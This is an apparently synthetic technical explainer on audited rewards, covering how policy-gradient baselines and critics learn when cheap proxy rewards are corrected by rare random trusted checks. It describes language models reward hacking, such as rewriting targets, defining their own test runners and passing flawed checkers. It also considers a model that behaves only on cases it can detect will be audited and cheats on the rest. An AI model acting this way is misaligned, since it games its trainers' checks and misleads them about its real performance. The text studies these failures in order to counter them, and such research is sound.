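# Learning value baselines and critics from rare, large audited rewards

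## Audited rewards, baselines and critics

An audited reward is a training signal for a reinforcement-learning system that combines an easily computed but fallible score on every output with a trustworthy, resource-intensive check on a small random share of them. Rarer checks get proportionally more weight, which keeps the signal correct on average. The idea comes from survey sampling, and it now matters in practice for training language models because the easily computed scores are often wrong and the trustworthy checks take too many resources to run on every output.

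### Policy-gradient training

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on everything before it. In reinforcement learning, such a distribution over actions is called a policy. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs*, describe the standard mapping, in which the state is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the old one with that token appended. The policy is the only source of randomness. The reward usually comes once, at the end of the response, and trainers usually don't discount it for the delay.

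The aim is to change the model's weights θ so that the expected reward J = E[R] goes up. The trouble is that nobody can differentiate a unit test, or a person's opinion, with respect to θ. Policy-gradient methods get round this with a small identity: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. For a prompt x and a response y with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on,

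∇J = Σ R(y) ∇π(y | x) = E[ R(y) ∇log π(y | x) ] = E[ Σₜ R(y) ∇log π(yₜ | sₜ) ]

where the first sum runs over all possible responses and sₜ is the state before token t. The gradient of the log-probability is the "score", hence the name score-function update. In practice the trainer samples some responses, multiplies each response's score by its reward, and steps in the average direction. This is the REINFORCE algorithm. It is right on average and very noisy. Every token in a response gets the same credit, the decisive one and the filler alike, and if all rewards are positive then the update pushes up everything the model happened to sample.

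Subtracting a number, called a baseline, from the reward first helps with this. If the baseline is 0.9, the reward of a typical response, then a response that earns 1 gets a weight of 0.1 instead of 1, and one that earns 0 gets −0.9. The usual baseline is the value function V(s), the expected reward from state s under the current policy. The advantage of a token is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same state. With a single reward at the end and no discount, the advantage is V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), the amount by which the token changed the expected reward. For the last token, the reward replaces V(sₜ₊₁).

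Suppose a model solves a coding prompt honestly nine times in ten, for a reward of 1, and cheats the rest of the time, for a reward of 0. The value before the first token is 0.9. If a single token commits the response to cheating, the value drops to 0 there, so that token has an advantage of −0.9 and the honest alternative has an advantage of +0.1. Later tokens have an advantage of zero because the reward is already determined. A trainer that knew the true value function could identify the one token responsible for the cheating, out of perhaps a thousand.

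The true value function is unknown, so the trainer fits a second network, the critic, to estimate it. The critic makes a prediction at every state, and the trainer fits these predictions to the rewards that followed, typically by minimising the squared difference. In proximal policy optimization (PPO), the best-known method of this kind for language models, the critic is typically a full-sized language model itself, which doubles the memory needed. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training uses critics only to reduce variance. Some robotics methods instead train the policy to maximise the critic's output directly.

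The critic's regression target can be the Monte Carlo return, meaning the reward observed after a state, or it can be based partly on the critic's own later predictions, which is called bootstrapping. Bootstrapping reduces noise, but using it in the advantage estimate can let the critic's errors bias the policy update. Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses, mixes the two in proportions set by a parameter λ. Many trainers no longer use a critic. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), for example, takes its baseline from other sampled responses to the same prompt. Yang and colleagues call critic-free methods the practical default, but also cite PPO variants that clearly benefited from a learned value function on long chains of reasoning.

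### Why audits are rare

In most training runs, the reward R is a proxy that is easy enough to compute for every response, and models learn to exploit it. A hack is a response that the proxy accepts but a trusted judge would reject. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) describes two coding environments where models learn to hack. In one, the model has to build an arithmetic expression that hits a target number, and it learns to rewrite the target in its own solution file. In the other, it defines its own test-running function, which the grader then executes.

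Checker errors can make training fail almost completely. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) trained a small model to replace the digits in a string according to fixed rules, using a checker that looked only at the last two digits. They also planted a hint in each prompt with the right ending and a wrong beginning. After ordinary GRPO training, the checker accepted 99.4% of the responses on test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

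Benchmarks in serious use are more reliable than that deliberately flawed toy, but they still pass many faulty solutions. *TestJack* (2026) describes an automated audit of coding-agent benchmarks, which counts a pass as refuted only when a new test of a stated requirement passes on the reference solution and fails on the agent's. The audit refuted 1,545 of 4,487 passing trials, or 34.4%. The rate ranged from 7.6% on SWE-bench Verified to 53.6% on SWE-Marathon, whose checkers were written from scratch.

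Those audits also give a rough idea of price. On three of the benchmarks a lighter, randomised version found 72.4% of the same refutations for 4,037 dollars in API fees, a saving of 84.6%. Auditing every passing trial there must then have cost about 26,000 dollars, or at least 6 dollars a trial. A training run that samples 512 responses at each of 1,000 steps would spend about 3 million dollars on audits at that price. Auditing 2% of the responses would cost about 61,000. Human experts would presumably cost more. (Cost is not always the obstacle: Li and colleagues say plainly that the strong checks in their own two environments were cheap enough to run on everything.)

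Monitoring the training data for signs of hacking cannot replace audits if the monitor has no other information. Moya and colleagues prove that the record of prompts, responses and proxy verdicts has the same distribution whether or not the accepted responses include hacks, so a monitor that uses only this record raises its alarm just as often when there are no hacks. The result doesn't cover someone who reads the responses and knows what cheating looks like, because that knowledge comes from outside the record. But that person is acting as a judge, so the method is again limited by how many responses a judge can read.

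### The audited reward

Suppose the trainer audits each response with a known probability p. Let Z be 1 if the audit happens and 0 if not. The audited reward is

audited = proxy + (Z/p) × (true − proxy)

where "true" is the trusted judge's verdict. An unaudited response keeps its proxy reward. An audited one gets the proxy plus the judge's correction, scaled up by 1/p to stand in for all the corrections that nobody made. For any given response, Z has mean p, so

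E[audited | response] = proxy + (p/p) × (true − proxy)
= proxy + true − proxy = true.

This holds however bad the proxy is, provided that the audit probability is known and above zero and the draw doesn't depend on what the judge would find. The policy also must not be able to tell in advance which responses will be audited, or it could behave well on those and cheat on the rest. Drawing Z after the response is finished prevents this.

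The audit probability can vary between responses, with suspicious ones audited more often, for example, so long as the trainer divides each correction by the probability that applied to it. The score-function update is linear in the reward, so replacing the true reward with the audited one leaves the expected update unchanged. Li and colleagues show that this still holds when the trainer subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, but not when it also divides by the group's standard deviation, as standard GRPO does.

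The cost is variance. For a fixed response, the only random part of the audited reward is Z/p, which has variance (1−p)/p. Multiply that by the squared correction, average over responses, and add the variance that the true reward has anyway:

Var(audited) = Var(true) + ((1−p)/p) × E[(true − proxy)²]

The second term is the audit noise. Its first factor is 1 when the trainer audits half of the responses, 9 at one in ten and 49 at one in fifty. Its second factor is the proxy's mean squared error, so a good proxy keeps the noise tolerable when audits are rare. The average is right however accurate the proxy is.

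### Where the formula comes from

Survey statisticians worked out most of this long ago. Horvitz and Thompson (1952), in *A Generalization of Sampling Without Replacement From a Finite Universe*, gave an unbiased estimate of a population total from a sample whose members had unequal chances of inclusion. The estimate is the sum of the sampled values, each divided by its probability of inclusion. The "difference estimator" adds a proxy. Lehtonen and Veijanen (2009), in *Design-based Methods of Estimation for Domains and Small Areas*, set it out in a form that matches the audited reward term by term. It sums a known approximate value for every member of the population, then adds the approximation errors of the sampled members, each divided by that member's probability of inclusion.

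Their worked example shows how much auxiliary information can reduce standard error. They estimated household income in regions of Western Finland from a sample of 1,000 out of 431,000 households. In the smallest regions, the standard error of the plain Horvitz–Thompson estimator averaged 11.9% of the estimate. A related estimator that used the known number of households and register data on employment and education reduced this to 6.8%.

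Lehtonen and Veijanen also warn that the plain method can give disastrous results, and cite Debabrata Basu's famous 1971 example. A circus owner wants the total weight of 50 elephants but will weigh only one. His statistician picks Sambo, a middling-sized elephant, with probability 99/100, and each of the other 49 with probability 1/4,900. If Sambo is picked, the estimate for the whole herd is slightly more than Sambo's own weight. If the huge Jumbo is picked, the estimate is 4,900 times Jumbo's weight. Over many draws the estimates average out to the true total, but each one is far too low or far too high.

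The idea of training AI systems this way owes much to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop* describes a system that consults a human with a very small probability before each action, and otherwise does what it predicts the human would have said. In posts from 2016, Christiano posed the corresponding learning problem under the name semi-supervised reinforcement learning. The agent acts in every episode but sees its true reward in only a small random share of them.

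The same estimator now also appears in the evaluation of AI agents. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends it as the default whenever there is a budget for human labels, with a fitted model's predictions as the proxy. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, provided each episode's prediction comes from a model fitted without that episode's audit.

### A running example

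In a numerical example, every response gets a proxy reward of 1. One response in ten is a hack with a true reward of 0, and the rest have a true reward of 1. The trainer audits 2% of responses at random, so p = 0.02.

An unaudited response gets a reward of 1, whether or not it is a hack. An audited honest response also gets 1, since there is nothing to correct. Only an audited hack gets a different reward, 1 + (0 − 1)/0.02 = −49. This rare, large value is a spike, and it occurs with probability 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002. Otherwise, with probability 0.998, the reward is 1. The mean is 0.998 − 0.098 = 0.9, the same as if every response were audited, but the variance is 0.09 + 49 × 0.1 = 4.99 instead of 0.09.

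A batch of 512 responses contains about ten audits. On average, nine confirm the proxy and one finds a hack, which produces a spike. But the number of spikes varies, and 36% of batches (0.998^512) have none. In those batches the average reward is exactly 1, and the roughly 51 hacks get the same reward as the other responses. One spike brings the batch average to 0.90, which is about right, and two bring it to 0.80.

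If there is no proxy, the formula still works with the proxy set to zero. The reward is then 50 for an audited honest response and 0 for everything else. The mean is again 0.9, but the variance rises to 0.09 + 49 × 0.9, or about 44.2, because the correction now supplies the whole reward.

| Design | Possible rewards | Chance of the rarer value | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full audit | 1 or 0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
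| Proxy, p = 0.28 | 1 or −2.57 | 0.028 | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| Proxy, p = 0.02 | 1 or −49 | 0.002 | 0.9 | 4.99 |
| No proxy, p = 0.02 | 0 or 50 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 44.2 |

The second row uses the audit rate from one of Li and colleagues' two environments, so the running example is much harsher than their experiments. In their run with this type of correction, a caught hack received −5.94, partly because they aimed for a penalty below the ordinary failure reward.

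Auditing only 2% of responses doesn't reduce the number of audits needed to estimate the average reward to a given precision. To match the precision of a full audit of 512 responses, the trainer would need about 28,400 responses, and auditing 2% of those takes 568 audits. The proxy gives every response a 1, so it can't distinguish hacks from other responses, and only the audits provide information. Random auditing does let the trainer spread a fixed number of audits thinly over a long run.

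The signal becomes even sparser as training succeeds. If training cuts the hacks from 10% to 1%, the variance falls to 0.5, but the spikes are as large as before and now occur only about once every ten batches.

The critic has to learn from targets that are almost all 1, with a −49 about once a batch. Its correct prediction at the start of a response is 0.9, although no response ever receives that reward. Within each hack, the correct prediction drops from 0.9 to 0 at some token. If the reward is right on average, what can still go wrong in the critic?

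## Why a wrong baseline need not bias the policy gradient

A critic can predict 0.5, or even −40, where the right answer is 0.9, and the policy update will still be right on average as long as the prediction carries no information about the action whose reward it adjusts. Williams (1992) proved this in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that introduced REINFORCE. The proof is a few lines long and shows where training code can go wrong.

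### The baseline lemma

Take a state s and a baseline b that depends only on s. Subtracting b from the reward takes b ∇log π(a | s) away from the update, where a is the sampled action. On average, that term is

E[ b ∇log π(a | s) ] = b Σₐ π(a | s) ∇log π(a | s)
= b Σₐ ∇π(a | s)
= b ∇ Σₐ π(a | s)
= b ∇1 = 0.

The first line writes the average as a sum, with b outside it because b is the same for every action. The second uses the policy-gradient identity again, in reverse. The probabilities add up to 1 whatever the model's weights are, so the gradient of their sum is zero, and multiplying it by b still gives zero, however large b is.

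In a one-token version of the running example, the model cheats with probability 0.1, and a single weight θ sets the log-odds of cheating. The score is then 0.9 for the cheating token and −0.1 for the honest one, which averages to 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0. With a baseline of 0.9, honest tokens contribute 0.9 × 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.009 to the expected update, and cheating tokens contribute 0.1 × (−0.9) × 0.9 = −0.081. With a baseline of −40, honest tokens contribute −3.69 and cheating tokens +3.60. Both pairs add up to the true gradient, −0.09, which lowers θ and makes cheating less likely.

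### What the baseline may depend on

The baseline b can also be random, as long as it is independent of the action given the state. The average of b times the score is then the product of their averages, which is zero because the average score is zero. Williams gives the condition in this form and applies it to a running average of past rewards, which is a valid baseline if it doesn't use the current output or reward. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, prove a version for sequences, in which the baseline for a token can be any function of what came before it.

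For audited rewards, the full condition is that the baseline is independent, given the state, of the sampled action, its reward and its audit result. The reward and audit result are included because they depend on the action. In the running example, only a hack can produce a correction of −50, so a baseline that has been updated with that correction is no longer independent of the action.

A baseline can use other responses' rewards without biasing the policy gradient, because the trainer samples those responses separately. Leave-one-out baselines, which average the rewards of the other responses to the same prompt, therefore add no bias. Neither does a critic whose estimates are wrong because of a reward spike in an earlier batch, however large the error.

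This argument applies only when the trainer subtracts the critic's prediction for the state before the action. With λ below 1, GAE also uses predictions for later states, which depend on the action, so errors in them can bias the estimate. Schulman and colleagues show that at λ = 1 the estimate is unbiased however inaccurate the critic is.

### How training code breaks the condition

The easiest mistake is to fit the critic to a new batch before computing that batch's advantages. Each response's reward then affects its own baseline. Schulman and colleagues avoid this by computing the advantages with the old critic first. They describe the extreme case of fitting first, in which the critic fits the batch perfectly, so every residual is zero and the policy update is zero.

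A critic that only partly fits the spikes still damages the policy update, but less than a full fit would. Suppose the critic predicts 0.9 everywhere and a batch of 512 contains one spike. The spike's squared error is about 2,490, while the other 511 responses add up to about 5, so training the critic consists almost entirely of fitting the spike. Suppose also that the critic can recognise that response from its text, and that its prediction for it moves halfway to the target, from 0.9 to −24.05, while its other predictions stay the same. If this happens to every spike, the expected update in the one-token example changes as follows.

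| Response | Share | Score | Reward minus old prediction | Contribution | Contribution after the leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.900 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.0090 | −0.0090 |
| Hack, no audit | 0.098 | 0.9 | 0.1 | +0.0088 | +0.0088 |
| Hack, audited | 0.002 | 0.9 | −49.9 | −0.0898 | −0.0449 |
| Total | 1 | | | −0.0900 | −0.0451 |

The update against cheating has halved. The contributions of the honest responses and the undetected hacks almost cancel, so nearly all of the learning signal comes from the rare, large audited rewards. Any part of such a reward that the critic learns to predict before the update is computed is missing from that update.

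A response's own reward can leak into its baseline, but this does much less harm when the baseline is a plain average than when it is a critic that reads the tokens. If seven responses to a prompt have a reward of 1 and one has a reward of −49, their average is −5.25. Subtracting it gives the −49 response a weight of −43.75 and each of the others 6.25, whereas a leave-one-out baseline would give −50 and 7.14. Every weight is exactly an eighth smaller in magnitude, which a slightly higher learning rate would undo. With a critic, all the responses to a prompt share their first state, but nearly every later state is unique, so the critic can memorise the reward that followed it. The leak then removes the signal from some tokens and not others, which changing the learning rate cannot correct.

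Some published work has used a biased gradient because the code fitted the baseline to the current batch before computing the gradient. Tucker, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) found this error in one implementation when they reviewed the code behind several papers on action-dependent baselines for *The Mirage of Action-Dependent Baselines in Reinforcement Learning*. When they fixed the order, the action-dependent baseline did no better than an ordinary state baseline. The biased version did best on one simulated robot, Humanoid, but the biased methods were unstable on another, HalfCheetah. So a little of this bias can be worth accepting for less noise. It looks less worthwhile with audited rewards, where the critic would absorb the rare, large rewards that carry the signal.

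Taking several passes over the same data, as PPO usually does, can cause the same leak. If the trainer recomputes the advantages between passes, the second pass uses a critic that has already trained on those rewards. Computing the advantages once, before the first pass, avoids this.

Repeated passes cause another problem. After the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses, so its score no longer averages to zero over them. PPO multiplies each term by the ratio of the new probability to the old one, which makes the average exactly zero again. But PPO also clips that ratio, as shown in the objective in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026). What the clip removes depends on the sign of the advantage, and therefore on the baseline.

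Clipping stops the baseline's error from cancelling. Suppose the first pass has cut the probability of cheating from 0.1 to 0.07, and the clip limits are 0.8 and 1.2. The ratio for cheating tokens is 0.7, so the clip removes every cheating token with a negative advantage from the gradient, including the spikes. With a baseline of 0.9, the remaining terms nearly cancel. With a baseline of 1.5, all advantages are negative, so the clip removes all the cheating tokens and the honest ones push θ up by 0.033, back towards cheating. That push stops when the ratio gets back to 0.8, which limits the damage.

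If the state reveals whether a case will be audited, say through a stray log message in the prompt, the audited reward is no longer a reliable estimate of the true reward. A model that behaves in the 2% of cases marked for audit and cheats in all the others earns an average audited reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.02. The lemma still holds, because the score averages to zero in every state, marked or not.

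Showing the audit draw to the critic but not the policy doesn't bias the policy gradient if the draw is independent of the response. Wei and colleagues give the general condition that a critic's extra inputs must be independent of the current action, given the state. Auditing suspicious responses more often breaks this condition. If the trainer audits 10% of hacks and 1% of honest responses, learning that a response was audited raises the probability that it is a hack from 10% to 53%. A critic that makes full use of this information shrinks the expected update from −0.09 to −0.047.

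### What a baseline can remove

So much for bias. The reason to have a baseline at all is to reduce noise, and here audited rewards leave it very little to do. Split the running example into two equally common classes of prompt, with hack rates of 2% and 18%. Their values are 0.98 and 0.82, the average is still 0.9, and the variance of the audited reward is still 4.99. That variance has two parts:

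Var(R) = Var(V(s)) + E[ Var(R | s) ]

A perfect state baseline removes only the first part, the variance between states. Each class is 0.08 away from the average, so this part is 0.08² = 0.0064. Knowing the exact value of every prompt therefore reduces the variance by 0.13%, from 4.99 to 4.9836.

The next table gives the mean squared difference between the reward and the baseline. If the length of the score vector is unrelated to the reward, a larger value makes the update noisier.

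| Baseline | Full audit | 2% audit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 5.80 |
| Constant 0.9 | 0.09 | 4.99 |
| Perfect for each prompt class | 0.0836 | 4.9836 |
| Perfect once the hack is visible in the text | 0 | 4.90 |

With a full audit, a constant baseline removes 90% of the total, and a perfect critic late in the response removes the rest. With 2% audits, the constant removes 14%, and a critic could remove at most another 0.09. The remaining 4.90 is audit noise. No state baseline can predict this noise, because the trainer draws the audit after the response is finished and so no state contains the outcome.

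Tucker and colleagues derive the same limit for the gradient. They split its variance into three parts, which come from the states sampled, the action the policy takes in each state, and everything that happens after the action. The baseline affects only the action part. On Humanoid, with observed returns, the part after the action was by far the largest, so even a perfect baseline that depended on the action would hardly have helped. They also found that learned baselines left far more variance than exact ones, so a better critic was worth having in that setting. In the running example, a better critic would help very little, because nearly all the noise comes from the audit draw.

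### The baseline with the least variance

The assumption behind that table, that the score's length has nothing to do with the reward, is often wrong at the token that matters most. Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004), in *Variance Reduction Techniques for Gradient Estimates in Reinforcement Learning*, derived the baseline that minimises the variance of the gradient. It is an average of the reward in which each action counts in proportion to its squared score:

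b\* = E[ ‖∇log π‖² R | s ] / E[ ‖∇log π‖² | s ]

Any baseline b other than b\* adds E[ ‖∇log π‖² (b − b\*)² ] to the variance. With two actions, the formula for b\* weights each action's reward by the probability of the other action. In the one-token example, that gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1, far below the value of 0.9. Cheating is rare, so its score ∇log π has a large norm, and its reward of 0 gets most of the weight.

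With a full audit, the baseline of 0.1 gives a gradient estimate with zero variance, because an honest token contributes 0.9 × (−0.1) and a cheating one −0.1 × 0.9, so every sample gives exactly −0.09. Using the value function as the baseline instead would add 0.09 × 0.8² = 0.0576 of variance. With 2% audits, the audit noise adds 0.1 × 0.9² × 49 = 3.97 to the gradient variance whatever the baseline is, so the extra 0.0576 is an increase of only 1.5%. Looking for the optimal baseline is not worth the trouble here, and it seldom is elsewhere. *Variance Reduction for Score Functions Using Optimal Baselines* (2022) gives examples where the optimal baseline is arbitrarily better than the value function, but concludes that the two usually perform about equally well.

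A badly wrong baseline does add variance. A baseline of −4 adds 0.09 × 4.1² = 1.51, which is 38% of the variance from audit noise.

### Equal variance, different policies

A baseline changes more than noise. Williams already knew of a simple REINFORCE-type algorithm that moves towards the best action on average but has some chance of settling permanently on a worse one. He also reported that the choice of baseline can greatly affect how training behaves, which his theorem could not explain.

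*Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) separated a baseline's other effects on learning from its effect on variance. The gradient variance is a quadratic function of the baseline with its minimum at b\*, so b\* + ε and b\* − ε give the same variance, and any difference in learning between them must have another cause. The paper compared them on a three-armed bandit (a one-step problem with three actions), with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0 and a starting policy that chose the best arm about 0.6% of the time. With ε = 0.5, all 15 plotted runs using b\* + ε ended at the best arm, while some using b\* − ε got stuck on a worse arm. Some runs using the minimum-variance baseline also got stuck. Every run using the value function as the baseline ended at the best arm, even though the value function does not minimise variance.

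When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the update raises the probability of whatever action the policy just took. The policy then takes that action more often, which reinforces it further. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. When the baseline is high, most rewards fall below it, so the update lowers the probability of recent actions and the policy keeps exploring. In a two-armed bandit with rewards of 1 and 0 and a baseline fixed at −1, between 5% and 22% of runs settled on the worthless arm, depending on the step size. In a gridworld with several rooms, the agent could not reach any goal with the lowest baseline. It earned more reward with higher baselines but never quite converged on the best route.

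Most of these results are for the natural policy gradient, which in a bandit divides each update by the probability of the action taken, so rare actions cause huge steps. For the ordinary gradient, Chung and colleagues prove eventual convergence in the two-armed case, though in their experiments it could still stay stuck near the wrong arm. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) shows that the natural gradient has unbounded variance with or without the value baseline, but converges to the best policy with it because the baseline makes the updates less aggressive.

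A critic trained on audited rewards has targets that are nearly all 1, so most of the time it will probably predict about 1, slightly above the true value of 0.9. This error is nearly harmless. If the critic predicts exactly 1, honest responses and undetected hacks get a weight of zero, and only spikes change the policy. If it predicts slightly more than 1, every response without a spike gets a small push down, which favors exploration.

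After a spike, the critic's prediction may drop far too low. Suppose it is −4 when the next batch comes in. Every response without a spike, including the undetected hacks, then gets a weight of +5. The lemma guarantees that these pushes cancel on average, but they don't cancel in any one batch. The number of hacks among 512 responses varies by about 7 around the expected 51. If a batch has 58 hacks and no spike (36% of batches have no spike), the update pushes the policy towards cheating by 0.066, not much less than the true gradient of 0.09 against it. A baseline of 4.2 is just as far from b\* and has the same variance, but the same batch would then push the policy away from cheating by 0.042.

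If a critic is usually slightly too high and occasionally far too low, its largest errors are in the dangerous direction, too low. It is uncertain how much this matters in a real run, because none of the bandit experiments had rare, large rewards, and a language model trained with small steps should be less prone to runaway commitment than a natural-gradient bandit. The effect depends on how far the critic drops after a spike and how many batches it takes to recover.

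## Fitting a critic to rare large targets

Squared error has a convenient property. If a critic predicts v in state s and its target is T, the expected loss is

E[ (T − v)² | s ] = Var(T | s) + ( E[T | s] − v )²

The first term doesn't depend on the prediction, and the second is zero when the prediction equals the average target. Audit noise therefore increases the loss without changing which prediction minimizes it. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, a critic trained on audited rewards would learn the right values.

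However, the loss barely changes near that minimum. In the running example, it is 4.99 for a critic that correctly predicts 0.9 and 5.00 for one that ignores hacks and predicts 1 everywhere. Training has to detect that 0.2% difference from about one spike per batch. Each spike also changes the critic a lot, and the long run of identical targets between spikes may leave the network less able to learn from the next one.

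### The number of spikes sets the accuracy

Take the two classes of prompt from before, with hack rates of 2% and 18% and values of 0.98 and 0.82. Suppose the trainer simply averages the rewards in each class and wants the gap of 0.16 to be two standard errors wide. With n responses per class, that requires

n = 4 × (sum of the two variances) / 0.16²

| | Full audit | 2% audit |
|---|---|---|
| Reward variance, 2% class | 0.0196 | 0.9996 |
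| Reward variance, 18% class | 0.1476 | 8.97 |
| Responses needed per class | 26 | 1,557 |
| Audits, both classes together | 52 | 62 |
| Hacks found, both classes together | 5 | 6 |

The number of responses goes up sixtyfold, but the last two rows hardly change. As with the overall average, rare auditing saves almost no audits: either way, the trainer can tell the classes apart after finding five or six hacks. (Training the critic on audited responses alone would remove the noise from scaling up, but not the shortage of audits.)

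An audited reward is 1, minus 50 if there is a spike, so learning the value of a state amounts to learning the probability of a spike there. *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events* (Wang, 2020) proves, for this kind of problem, that the variance of the estimate shrinks with the number of events, not the number of observations. Discarding most of the non-events does not increase the variance in the limit, provided that the remaining non-events still far outnumber the events and the estimate corrects for the discarded ones. Duplicating the events adds no information and can make the estimate worse, so replaying old spikes to the critic is no substitute for new audits. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends the main result to non-linear models.

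After k spikes, the estimated spike rate has a relative error of about 1/√k. Estimating the average value alone to within 0.01, a tenth of the gap between 0.9 and 1, takes about 100 spikes. That requires about 50,000 responses, or nearly 100 batches. Estimating a separate value for each prompt is impractical because a typical prompt produces one spike in 500 responses, which takes about 62 passes over the prompts at eight responses per pass.

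Learning the value is easier late in a response, if the critic can recognise a hack from the text. The true value of a hack is then 0, and its reward has a variance of 49. About 196 hacks, four of them audited, would separate that value from 1 by two standard errors, and the running example produces that many hacks in four batches. But the critic must group all 196 together, even though only the four audited hacks have targets that differ from those for honest work.

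The same count appears in reinforcement-learning theory. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, analysed temporal-difference (TD) learning, the standard form of bootstrapping, in environments where a rare event such as a failed network link has a large effect on the value. If the event has probability ε, only about εN of N observed steps carry information about it, and the noise in those few steps causes most of the error. They made the event more common in a simulator and reweighted the results. In one test, a rare state had a probability of 0.001 and a reward of around 10,000. Ordinary TD learning was less accurate than their method even with 2,300 times as many steps. In another test, the method learned to simulate link failures about every 54 days instead of every 1,460.

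Audited rewards already include that reweighting as the division by p. Simulating more link failures is free, but making spikes more common means raising p and paying for more audits. The trainer can still direct audits towards suspicious responses, which is the nearest equivalent of what Frank and colleagues did.

Bootstrapping can sometimes overcome the shortage of rare events. In *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction*, Cheng and Weare (2024) note that Monte Carlo estimation of a small value u often takes a number of samples proportional to 1/u, and prove that a TD method can need far fewer. In their examples, a rare event is the end of a long chain of fairly likely small steps, so the learner can estimate each step from plentiful data and combine the results. An audit, by contrast, is a single draw with a probability of 0.02 and has no intermediate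 states to break it into. In their bound, a transition of probability q that can happen in only one way still contributes a term proportional to 1/q, and for an audit 1/q is 50.

### What one spike does to a prediction

Even where the data would be sufficient, the critic has to learn from them one step at a time. Suppose that it makes a single prediction V for all prompts and updates it after every response:

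V ← V + 0.01 × (target − V)

If V starts at 1, it stays there until the first spike, which changes it by 0.01 × (−49 − 1) = −0.5. The next two targets of 1 raise it from 0.5 to 0.505 and then to 0.51. It takes 69 responses to get back to 0.75 and 160 to get back to 0.9, the correct value, after which it keeps rising towards 1. On average the next spike comes after 500 responses.

The long-run mean of V is 0.90, which is the correct value. The variance of V is step size / (2 − step size) times the variance of the target, or 0.01/1.99 × 4.99 = 0.025, so its standard deviation is 0.16. But V is within 0.05 of its mean only 15% of the time. For x up to 0.5, the probability that V lies within x of 1 is about 0.97 × (x/0.5)^0.2, so the median is 0.98 and V is too high about 70% of the time. About 3% of the time V is below 0.5, usually because two spikes came close together.

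A smaller step reduces the noise but makes the critic lag behind the policy. Suppose training raises the true value by 0.09 every 100 batches of 512, as it would if the hack rate fell from 10% to 1% in that time. The lag is the change in value per response divided by the step size. For simplicity, the next table holds the variance of the target at 4.99.

| Step size | Responses it averages over | Noise (standard deviation) | Lag |
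|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.0002 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| 0.00014 | 7,100 | 0.019 | 0.013 |
| 0.00004 | 25,000 | 0.010 | 0.044 |

The third row is close to the best compromise, with a total error of roughly 0.022. Under a full audit, the best step would be larger and the total error would be about 0.006. The best achievable error grows with the cube root of the variance, so multiplying the variance by 55 multiplies the error by only 3.8. That increase is tolerable for one number shared by all prompts, but a real critic has to make different predictions for different states, with fewer spikes to learn from for each.

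van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, saw the same compromise in a small neural network. The network had to convert binary numbers between 0 and 1,023 into their values, but every thousandth example was the number 65,535. After a search over step sizes, plain gradient descent did best with a small one, about 0.0003, that avoided harmful jumps, and its error was then almost flat between the large targets. A version that rescaled the targets as it went could use a step ten times larger and did much better. Their task was kinder than auditing in one respect. The huge target always came with the same input, all sixteen bits set to 1, so the network could learn to expect it. Nothing in a response reveals that it will be audited.

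Large targets can stop an actor-critic method from learning, even when they aren't rare. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) reports a test on Catch, a very simple game, in which a standard method scored 0.99 with ordinary rewards and 0.002 when every reward was 1,000 times larger. Rescaling the critic's targets raised the score to 0.996.

### How Adam treats a rare gradient

Language models are usually trained with Adam, an optimizer that divides each parameter's update by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. This limits how far a spike from a rare, large target can move the critic. *Return-based Scaling* (2021) found that Adam brought updates within a small range, at least when losses were large, and that the same agent learned almost nothing on Atari games with plain gradient descent.

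Adam can also shrink the rare gradients more than the common ones. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (Reddi, Kale and Kumar, 2019) gives an example with one parameter between −1 and 1. On every third step the gradient is a large number C, which pushes the parameter down, and on the other two steps it is −1, which pushes it up. The large gradient outweighs the other two, so the best value is −1. With a short enough memory, Adam ends up at +1, the worst value. Each large gradient raises the running average just when Adam divides by it, and the average has shrunk again by the time the small gradients arrive.

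How much this matters depends on the length of the memory, which the parameter β₂ controls. Suppose the hack rate has fallen to 1% and the trainer updates the critic on 64 responses at a time, so a spike arrives about once in 80 updates. At β₂ = 0.999, which Reddi and colleagues give as the usual recommendation, the average covers about a thousand updates and a dozen spikes, and the distortion is about 2%. At β₂ = 0.95, which *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) describes as a common setting, it covers only about 20 updates. If the spikes are evenly spaced and there is no momentum, a spike then has only about 30% of the weight it should have relative to other updates, and a single prediction settles at 0.997 instead of 0.99. *Adam symmetry theorem* also proves that Adam's error bound contains an extra term, set by the batch size and β₂, that doesn't go away as the learning rate shrinks.

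The distortion is small in absolute terms, but it grows as hacks become rarer. With optimizer settings copied from ordinary language-model training, the critic may lose what it learned from one large target before the next one arrives.

### Clipping and robust losses

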